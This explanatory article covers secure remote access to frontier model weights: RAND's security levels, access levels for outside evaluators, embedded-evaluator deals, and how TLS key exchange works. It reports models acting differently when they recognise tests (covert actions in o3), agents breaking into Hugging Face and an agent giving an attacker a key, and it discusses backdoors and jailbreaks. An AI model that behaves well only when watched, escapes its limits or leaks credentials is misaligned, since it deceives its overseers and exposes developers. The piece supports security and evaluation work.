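# Secure remote access to frontier model weights and evaluation sessions

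## What remote access to a frontier model means and who needs it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The companies that train them, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, run them on servers in data centres, and nearly everyone who works with them, including the staff who built them, connects over a network. Remote access covers all of these connections, from a single question sent to an unreleased model up to a session in which someone can read the model's internal numbers. Secure remote access lets authorised people and programs do their work without letting them, or anyone listening in, copy the model or learn the other side's secrets.

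Suppose a model in a distant data centre starts giving garbled answers to long questions, and an engineer at the company that owns it wants to know why. She opens an encrypted connection from her office, attaches a debugging tool to the running model and steps through its calculation layer by layer. She does not know in advance which numbers she will need, so the tool can read all of them.

An outside evaluator's session is different. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has described how its researchers connect from its own systems to models that developers have not yet released. A researcher logs in with a cryptographic key held on a device, connects through a VPN (an encrypted tunnel into METR's internal network) and sends requests through a proxy that checks an access token on each one. Inside METR the model has a codename such as "playful-panda", and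 only the people assigned to that evaluation can see its answers. Both sessions may use the same encryption, but only the engineer could take a copy of the model, because the evaluator receives only its output.

### Weights, and why one copied file is the whole model

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one) in a text. It converts the text into numbers and combines them with billions of stored numbers, called weights, through multiplication and addition. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs are good, so the weights contain the results of the developer's spending on computing power, data and research. After training, they are just data in one or more files.

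*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, compares the cost of producing a model's weights with the cost of running the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief might work out from the weights. The gap has not closed since those figures were published. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, puts the investment behind the most powerful models in the billions.

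Theft also removes the developer's control over how the model is used. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever steals the weights can undo that training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. The thief can then distribute the unrestricted version at scale, a danger that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also describes. Nobody can recall the copies, and RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

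Using a model gives someone much less control than holding its weights. A customer who sends text to the developer's server and gets text back depends on the developer for every answer, and the developer can watch the traffic, refuse requests or close the account. Even so, a rival can train a cheaper model on the answers, a practice called distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) discusses this practice. Evaluators who receive the model's token probabilities as well as its text may also be able to infer its size.

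People who are only meant to use a model can also extract its weights through software that seems harmless, and RAND gives two examples. A program that returns one weight at a time, by its position in the file, will return all of them if someone runs it enough times. A program that scores the model with any formula a researcher chooses and returns the score is no safer, because a skilled engineer can choose formulas whose scores reveal the weights. RAND therefore recommends that even authorised staff work only through interfaces that make copying hard. For ordinary use, the interface would accept text and return tokens. For research on training, RAND suggests two functions, one that runs the model forward and returns the final layer's results, and one that carries error signals backward through the model and returns only those for the input. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including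 popular debugging software, don't meet this standard because they give full access to the weights, as the engineer's session does.

### Keys, signatures and enclaves

A public key and a private key are a pair of linked numbers. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. The owner can use the private key to make a digital signature, a number computed from the key and a message, which anyone can check using the public key. If someone alters a single character of the message, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly this message. It does not show that the message is true or that only the owner has the private key.

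The two ends of a connection agree on a session key, a temporary secret that both use to encrypt and decrypt only that connection's traffic and then discard. They use their long-lived keys to prove who they are while agreeing on the session key.

An enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, the chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publicly vouches for the matching public key. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops. The chip can also perform remote attestation, in which it signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software inside the enclave so that a distant party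 can check which program will receive its data before sending any. This guarantee depends on trusting the manufacturer, who could defeat it together with the machine's operator. Anyone who obtained the chip's secrets could also defeat it. Badly written software inside the enclave can leak the data without any attack on the hardware.

### Who connects, and what each side keeps secret

Insiders, people with legitimate access inside the company, train the model, repair it and keep it running. Experts disagree about how many of them need access to the weights. Some whom RAND interviewed thought the weights could be secure only if the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's benchmark for protection against insiders allows 100 people to run arbitrary code on the weights with a cap on output, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated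 network, and 20 to make copies. Practice has been looser than this, and Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were still sometimes on researchers' own laptops.

Other secrets are more widely accessible than weights. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report from late 2026, anybody at OpenAI with access to its main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive code elsewhere and that the repository does not contain the weights. According to the same report, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

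Evaluators are outside bodies that test a model, such as government institutes and nonprofits. Most can send queries and see outputs, sometimes including the reasoning text the model writes before it answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but concede that without safeguards such access also makes tampering and theft of the weights easier. Some evaluators also get access close to an insider's. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly like that of its own risk teams, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator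 METR employee-level access to its models*.

AI agents are the newest party to need remote access. An agent is a program in which a model takes actions, such as running commands or opening connections, to carry out a task. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents already in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. An agent that does an engineer's work needs some of the engineer's access, and it may connect to the servers that hold its own weights.

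A developer needs to protect more than the weights and the code that runs them. In August, METR (2026) described how it classifies the information it handles. One sensitive class includes the outputs of unreleased models, credentials for accessing those models, and access to hidden reasoning text or to versions without the usual safeguards. A more sensitive class covers facts about architecture and training, release dates, and internal incidents. Holding this information makes the evaluator a target too. In May 2026, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems, tried stolen passwords, and attempted to trick its staff. METR found no evidence that they reached any non-public data.

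An evaluator needs to keep its test questions and scoring methods secret. If the questions enter the training data, a later model may score well because it has seen the answers, so its score no longer measures ability. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of the 31 models examined. Leakage can happen by accident, despite contracts and promises to keep no logs, because an evaluator who tests through the developer's ordinary interface sends the developer every question in readable form. The evaluator could avoid this by running its own copy of the weights privately, but Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to protect a benchmark.

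### RAND's threat model and its five levels

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. The usual starting point for model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 people from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, like unpatched software and guessed passwords. Others, such as bribery, planted job candidates, compromised suppliers and armed raids, don't require breaking in over the network.

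The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector would be for five classes of attacker. RAND then assigned defences to five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it counters.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Who might mount it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
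| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts | Individual professionals; skilled groups pursuing a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in a handful of cases |

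The requirements rise steeply across the levels. At SL2, the weights may be stored only on servers, not on laptops. SL3 adds the restricted interfaces and the limits on staff numbers. From SL4 on, the critical protections must be in hardware, because RAND no longer considers software trustworthy against the attackers at those levels. At SL5, the weights must also stay on a completely isolated network except in production use. RAND says the first four levels should "likely" thwart their attackers, but only that one could "plausibly" claim the same of SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5.

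The levels are expert judgement, as RAND acknowledges. Its interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Security at any level is also only as good as its weakest part, since excellent software security doesn't stop a bribed employee or protect a forgotten second copy of the weights. RAND considered only theft and copying, not tampering with a model or misuse of legitimate connections to it.

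Later work has filled some of these gaps. *AI Integrity* (2026) applies the top two levels to tampering, such as planting hidden loyalties in a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, sets out 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own for research ideas. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because a short conversation may be enough to pass one on, whereas a company can gather its weights on a few servers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, begins to turn the top level into a draft standard and counts misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct form of insider threat. Companies define their own standards similarly. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), names criminals, corporate spies and the company's own employees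 among the attackers it covers, but includes state programmes only where they use broad, untargeted techniques.

People also use the levels to grade companies. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. In December 2026, according to ProtoThema, two people familiar with security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that both companies were at or slightly below level three. An informal guess and two unnamed sources are weak evidence, but they agree, and they suggest that the companies made little progress in a year and a half. RAND's defences against insiders become substantial at SL3, so a company just short of that level may be weakest in sessions like the engineer's.

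### The line and its ends

Encryption protects data as it travels between two endpoints. Someone who taps the connection between the engineer's office and the data centre gets only scrambled data and cannot alter it without detection. At each end, software must turn the data back into readable form before it can be used. From then on, its security depends on the endpoint, meaning the person, machine or program that now has the data.

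In March 2026, an attacker stole a key that gave METR access to a developer's public models. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the application silently switched off its login check. The attacker found the server, asked an agent for the key, and got it. For three weeks the attacker used the models on METR's account, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. The attacker didn't need to break any encryption because the key was genuine.

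An authorized person can also misuse a connection. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to look up internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. In an ordinary evaluation, the developer is at one end of the connection, so encryption doesn't keep the evaluator's secret questions from it. Stronger encryption would not help in any of these cases. Knowing more about who or what is at the other end, and limiting how much it receives, might help.

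## Choosing how much access to give and by which route

Before anyone opens a connection, the developer and the evaluator have to agree on how much of the model the evaluator will see and where the work will happen. These are separate decisions. An evaluator can study a model's internals in detail through an interface on the developer's servers without holding the weights. An evaluator who receives the weights may still know nothing about how the company trained them or how it handles incidents. An evaluator with too little access can miss the danger they are testing for, but giving them more than they need increases what a thief could get by stealing their password.

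### Three levels of access

The labels black-box, grey-box and white-box describe only what an evaluator can do with the model. Charnock and colleagues also consider what the company tells the evaluator and how long the evaluator has, and combine these factors into access levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3.

AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, but it gives the evaluator much more than a customer gets. The evaluator can query the model before release, try versions saved at different points in training, and read the chain of thought (the model's reasoning text). The developer also provides a "helpful-only" variant, which it has not trained to refuse, and lets the evaluator switch off the classifiers, separate filters that screen prompts and answers. This is enough access to look for dangerous abilities and for jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safety training). The evaluator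 can also estimate how much protection the filters give by running the same prompts with them on and off. The reasoning text helps to tell a model that can't do a task from one that has declined to. But an evaluator at AL1 can't put much confidence in tests that find nothing wrong, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

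At AL2 the evaluator can also see the probability the model gives to each token, change how the model picks tokens, and fine-tune the model (train it further) on data the evaluator chooses. With the probabilities, a tester can directly calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer. If the model would give that answer once in a thousand tries, a black-box tester may need thousands of runs to notice it. Fine-tuning shows what the model could do after a little more training, which gives a better upper limit on its abilities than prompting alone.

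AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It adds the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and its gradients, which show how the result would change if those numbers changed. The evaluator can fine-tune the model with a custom loss function, the formula that sets what training rewards or penalizes. It also gets full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. With activations, a tester can build probes, simple detectors that look for signs that the model internally represents its statement as a lie, or can alter the activations midway through processing and observe the effect. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, so most of the evidence for AL3 comes from models with public weights.

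All three levels assume at least 20 business days of testing, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time, since token probabilities give firm results from fewer runs. Extra information about the model can also help evaluators put results in context sooner, but it is less useful when they have little time to read it.

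### The dispute over seeing inside

The case for giving evaluators deeper access has grown stronger because models now often recognise tests. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues that a deceptive model that can spot a test could behave well for the evaluator and badly for customers. Apollo and OpenAI had tested this on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages in another set of runs, the share fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent.

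Reading a model's chain of thought shows that it suspects it is being tested only if it writes that suspicion down. Anthropic examined its Mythos Preview model with probes and a tool that puts activations into words, and found unspoken awareness of testing in 6.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.8 percent where the model mentioned it. The accuracy of these figures depends on how well the tools read the activations, which nobody can check against a known answer. If the figures are even roughly right, an evaluator who sees only text misses most cases in which the model is aware of being tested.

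Apollo Research therefore asks for at least raw reasoning text, fine-tuning, model variants with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer suppresses a model's awareness of testing in its own evaluations, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. If the developer's own testers had some kind of access, Apollo thinks the developer should have to show that outsiders don't need it. Apollo would itself benefit from this access, and its experiments don't all support the same depth of access. The o3 result required only editing the reasoning text and letting the model continue, which is more than a black-box evaluator can do but much less than AL3 allows.

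Developers worry mainly about leaks. Token probabilities alone can reveal a model's size, and activations and gradients reveal more, in some cases even weights. Fine-tuning experiments produce methods for removing safeguards, which are dangerous if stolen. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Evaluations also take staff time, and the model may change so much during a long one that the tested version isn't the one that goes on sale. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Such control is a problem because the same information can also be evidence about risk.

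Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 clearly within reach today. Their view seems right for AL2, but it is too hasty for AL3, because a custom loss function is very close to RAND's example of an unsafe interface, a program that scores a model with any formula a researcher chooses. An interface for AL3 would have to restrict the formulas or the amount of data it returns, and either restriction removes some of the freedom that makes AL3 worth having.

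### Four routes and what each side exposes

Most outside testing runs over an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The developer keeps the weights but shares the model's answers and any internals the interface returns. It can also see every question the evaluator sends. OpenAI has supported this general kind of testing on early versions of its models since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking among the subjects that outsiders assessed for GPT-5.

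An evaluator who works inside the company, with access like an employee's, can see source code, training records and incident reports as well as the model, and can hear what the staff say about them. Evaluators can't check whether a company follows its own safety rules by any other route. But the evaluator usually works on the company's machines, where the company could observe its methods and half-finished conclusions, and depends on the company's goodwill to stay. Lack of time can limit the work more than either of these. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis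 to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or missing key details.

Running the test in an enclave can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator, as long as both trust the hardware.

The remaining route is to send the evaluator the weights. The evaluator can then run any test without exposing anything to the developer, but the developer permanently exposes the whole model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, describe how Meta did this in February 2023. It distributed LLaMA, then a frontier model under development, to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying model, data and software. The full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate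 protection, citing a letter from two US senators to Meta's chief executive. Meta had chosen who could receive the model but could not control any copy after delivery. An air-gapped design like the one in the draft SL5 standard, which keeps the weights on an isolated network, would rule this route out.

### Which kinds of access carry the most risk

Hurel and colleagues wrote their study for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. It draws on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations, government and the security industry, and on three online workshops between October and December 2025. Google funded the project and has an interest in how much access evaluators get, although the paper says its views are not necessarily Google's.

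The study names seven risks:

- theft of a working copy of the model, including by training a replica on its answers;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model;
- manipulation of the model itself;
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials, such as passwords and access keys;
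- access persistence, meaning access that stays open after the authorised period.

A matrix in the paper rates how much each type of access contributes to these risks and to the use of the model as a weapon that may result from them. The types range from plain querying to control of the computers that run the model. The paper gives their number as six in one place and seven in another, but the matrix has eight rows. A rating of "high" means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably but isn't the main means of attack, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly.

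Write access, the ability to change a model's weights, activations or safety controls, is rated the riskiest type of access. It rates high for manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation and access persistence, while no other type has more than two high ratings. Someone who can write to the weights can remove the safety training or plant a backdoor, and everyone who uses the model afterwards gets the altered version, whereas a jailbreak affects one session without changing the model. Read access to the internals rates high for theft but does not let anyone change what customers receive. Plain querying is among the safest types overall, but it still rates high for jailbreaks and medium for theft.

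The result is in tension with the access levels, because fine-tuning is a form of write access and belongs to AL2, the level that Charnock and colleagues think companies could grant now. The result and their view are compatible if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes the copy afterwards. Hurel and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call sandboxed fine-tuning. A backdoor in that copy never reaches a customer, although someone could still misuse the copy while it exists.

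Stolen credentials and lingering access worsen all the other risks because they change who is using the access, or for how long. A thief with an evaluator's login can do whatever the evaluator could do, however carefully the developer chose the evaluator. One theft can also lead to another. In August 2025 Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens (digital passes) from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to take large volumes of data, which they searched for more passwords and keys. An account that stays open after the work has ended gives a thief more time, which helps with slow attacks such as collecting enough answers to train a replica of the model. The obvious remedy is to make credentials expire automatically.

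Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. At least one cell in their matrix is hard to accept, because it marks access persistence as not applicable to reading a model's internals, yet someone with read access whose account stayed open could copy the next version of the model. The top rating for write access is easier to trust because it follows from what write access lets someone do and doesn't depend on which experts RUSI invited.

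### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. That month, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. The two companies then settled on very different terms.

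Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on its safety work, so it shows the information to evaluators and has them share their evidence and conclusions. The six METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks, because these evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

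METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest tier's terms.

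OpenAI followed on 16 November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. They can access some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each has a limited task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo has six people and four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. Goodfire will analyse model internals, which no outsider had done on a closed model as of January, but it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

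OpenAI keeps more control over what is published. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes terms under which the company may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to ask assessors to delay publication for responsible disclosure periods.

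Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out in unusual detail the conditions of a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access and may request redactions. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will disclose which requests OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

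Critics said the same of the whole programme. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the question inside access is best suited to answer. METR's terms at Anthropic come closer to the September promise, but Anthropic also chose its own evaluator.

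### What the EU Code requires

European rules give evaluators some leverage in these negotiations. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also commit to giving independent external evaluators enough access, information, time and resources, including access to internal components and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, signatories must also let outside evaluators use the versions with the fewest safeguards and read the models' chains of thought.

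What counts as "appropriate" access remains open. Under the Code, it may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On their reading, AL1 is the least a signatory can offer, but they concede that others could interpret the Code differently. Apollo Research wants official guidelines to count activations as part of state-of-the-art access. It points out that the Code already lists activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's in-house evaluators.

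### Matching access to the question

Every type of access carries some risk, so it makes sense to start from the questions the evaluation has to answer and give the least access needed to answer them. None of the questions below requires the weights to leave the developer's control.

| Question | Least sufficient access | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Do the safeguards stop misuse? | AL1: outputs with the filters on and off | API |
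| How well does the model do on a test that must stay secret? | Black-box queries | Enclave |
| What could the model do if it never refused? | AL1 for a first estimate; fine-tuning (AL2) for a firmer upper limit | API, with fine-tuning on a disposable copy |
| Does the model behave better because it recognises a test? | Reasoning text that the tester can read and edit; activations if the model may be hiding its suspicion | API that limits what it returns |
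| Does the model have a backdoor or a hidden goal? | AL3 | Restricted interface on the developer's servers, or work on site |
| Does the company follow its own safety rules? | Training records, incident reports and private interviews with staff | Inside the company |

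## Setting up the encrypted channel

The evaluator's computer has to reach the developer's server across networks that neither side controls. The two machines need to agree on a session key that nobody else has, but an attacker might be watching every message they exchange to do so. The engineer connecting from her office has the same problem. Most such connections use TLS (Transport Layer Security, which also protects web pages), SSH (which engineers use to run commands on distant machines) or a VPN protocol. All of these build on a method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

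### Agreeing on a secret in public

The two sides start with two public numbers, a prime p and a base g. Real primes have hundreds of digits, but p = 23 and g = 5 are enough to show the steps. The evaluator's machine picks 6 as its secret. It calculates 5⁶ = 15,625, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The server picks 15 as its secret and sends 19, the remainder when 23 divides 5¹⁵. Each machine then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again keeps only the remainder ("mod 23"):

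- the evaluator's machine calculates 19⁶ mod 23 = 2
- the developer's server calculates 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both get 2 because both have calculated 5⁹⁰ mod 23, one as (5¹⁵)⁶ and the other as (5⁶)¹⁵. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19, but not 6, 15 or 2. To find the 2, she must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. This is called the discrete logarithm problem. With p = 23, she can try all 22 possibilities by hand. With a well-chosen prime of 2,048 bits, about 617 digits, no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer solve it in a useful time. Most connections today use a variant called X25519, which works with points on an elliptic curve instead of remainders and needs public values of only 32 bytes.

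### Why both sides have to sign

The exchange protects against an attacker who only listens, but not against one who can also change the traffic. Suppose such an attacker picks her own secret, 3, and calculates 5³ mod 23 = 10. She intercepts the 8 and the 19 and sends 10 to both sides. The evaluator's machine then calculates 10⁶ mod 23 = 6, and the server calculates 10¹⁵ mod 23 = 5. She can calculate both results too, since 8³ mod 23 = 6 and 19³ mod 23 = 5. She now shares one key with each side, so she can decrypt every message, read or alter it, and encrypt it again for the other side without either machine detecting her.

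To prevent this, each side uses its own long-lived private key to sign the transcript, meaning all the messages it has sent and received so far. The server signs a transcript in which it received 10 and sent 19, but the evaluator's machine sent 8 and received 10. The server's signature therefore doesn't match the machine's own transcript, and the machine ends the connection. The interceptor would need the server's private key to sign a transcript that matches.

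Each side signs a transcript of the handshake that includes fresh random numbers from both sides, which lets them detect two attacks that would be possible if each signed only its own public value. An attacker who had learned the secret behind an old signed value could send that value again. An attacker could also edit the list of algorithms on offer so that the two sides settled on the weakest.

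Each side still has to know which public key belongs to the other. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that links a name to a public key. Web browsers trust dozens of authorities, any of which could issue a false certificate by mistake or under pressure. A developer and an evaluator who already know each other can reduce this risk by accepting certificates only from one authority they have chosen.

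### The TLS 1.3 handshake

The current version of TLS, 1.3, dates from August 2018. In slides for the National Cryptologic Foundation, Stanger (2026) lists what its designers removed, including an older way of exchanging keys with RSA, and notes that no earlier version will get algorithms that resist quantum computers. On an ordinary website only the server proves who it is. In a session with an unreleased model both sides should present certificates, an arrangement known as mutual TLS. The messages then go as follows:

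1. ClientHello. The evaluator's machine sends the algorithms it supports, a fresh random number and its public Diffie-Hellman value, the 8 of the example. It usually also sends the name of the server it wants, in readable form.
2. ServerHello. The server chooses the algorithms and sends its own random number and public value, the 19. Both machines can now calculate the shared secret, and they encrypt every later message.
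3. EncryptedExtensions. The server sends the remaining settings, such as which application protocol to use.
4. CertificateRequest. The server asks the evaluator's machine to identify itself. Ordinary websites leave this message out.
5. Certificate. The server sends its certificate, along with any others that link it to the authority.
6. CertificateVerify. The server signs a hash of the whole transcript so far, which is the step that catches the interceptor.
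7. Finished. The server sends a check value that it calculates from the transcript and the shared secret. This confirms that the party that signed also knows the secret.
8. The evaluator's machine answers with its own Certificate, CertificateVerify and Finished messages.

Both machines then use the shared secret and the transcript to derive new keys for the session's data, one for each direction. The handshake takes one round trip, after which the evaluator's machine can send its first request.

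A careless setup can send data to a client the server has not authenticated. The server may start sending data right after its own Finished message, before it knows who is connecting. It may also continue after a client with no certificate answers its request with an empty Certificate message, so requesting a certificate does not ensure authentication unless the server also requires one. Even a correct certificate proves only that the other side has a private key, not what software it is running, so some systems add attestation to the handshake or run it immediately afterwards.

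### Forward secrecy

A protocol has forward secrecy if an attacker who records a session and obtains both sides' long-term private keys after it ends still can't learn the session key. This assumes that both sides have erased their temporary secrets.

The RSA key exchange that TLS 1.3 dropped lacks forward secrecy. The client picked a random secret, encrypted it with the server's long-lived public key and sent it to the server. Someone who recorded three years of traffic and later found the private key on an old backup disk could decrypt the secret for every session and read all the traffic.

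With ephemeral keys, each side makes a Diffie-Hellman secret for one session and then deletes it, and the long-lived key is used only for signing. The same thief still gets the signing key, but it doesn't help to recover the deleted secrets, 6 and 15.

Forward secrecy does not protect sessions that begin after a private key is stolen. A thief with the server's key can pose as the developer and collect the evaluator's secret questions, but she has to intercept each new connection, which is riskier than listening. She also can't pass the session on to the real model, because the real server requires a signature that only the evaluator's key can make. A thief with the evaluator's key can log in as the evaluator.

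Session resumption can weaken forward secrecy. To make reconnecting faster, a TLS server can issue a ticket that lets both machines resume from a secret they derived in the earlier session. TLS 1.3 allows them to add a fresh Diffie-Hellman exchange when they resume, which restores forward secrecy. If they skip it, anyone who later obtains the old secret can read the resumed session. Many servers put that secret inside the ticket and encrypt it with their own ticket key. An attacker who steals this key can decrypt every recorded ticket encrypted with it, along with every recorded session that resumed from one of those tickets without the fresh exchange. Resumption also skips the certificate check, so an evaluator whose access the developer has just withdrawn may get back in with a ticket up to seven days old, unless the server checks their authorization again.

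A client with a ticket can send its first request alongside the ClientHello. This early data has no forward secrecy, because the server has not yet contributed fresh key material. An attacker can also copy the data and resend it to the server. That is harmless if the request fetches a web page, but it could start a duplicate fine-tuning run.

Long connections delay the protection, which begins only when both machines erase the key. If the engineer leaves her debugging session open for a week, the key may stay in memory the whole time, and anyone who copies it on the last day can decrypt all of the session's traffic up to that point.

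### Rekeying and recovery

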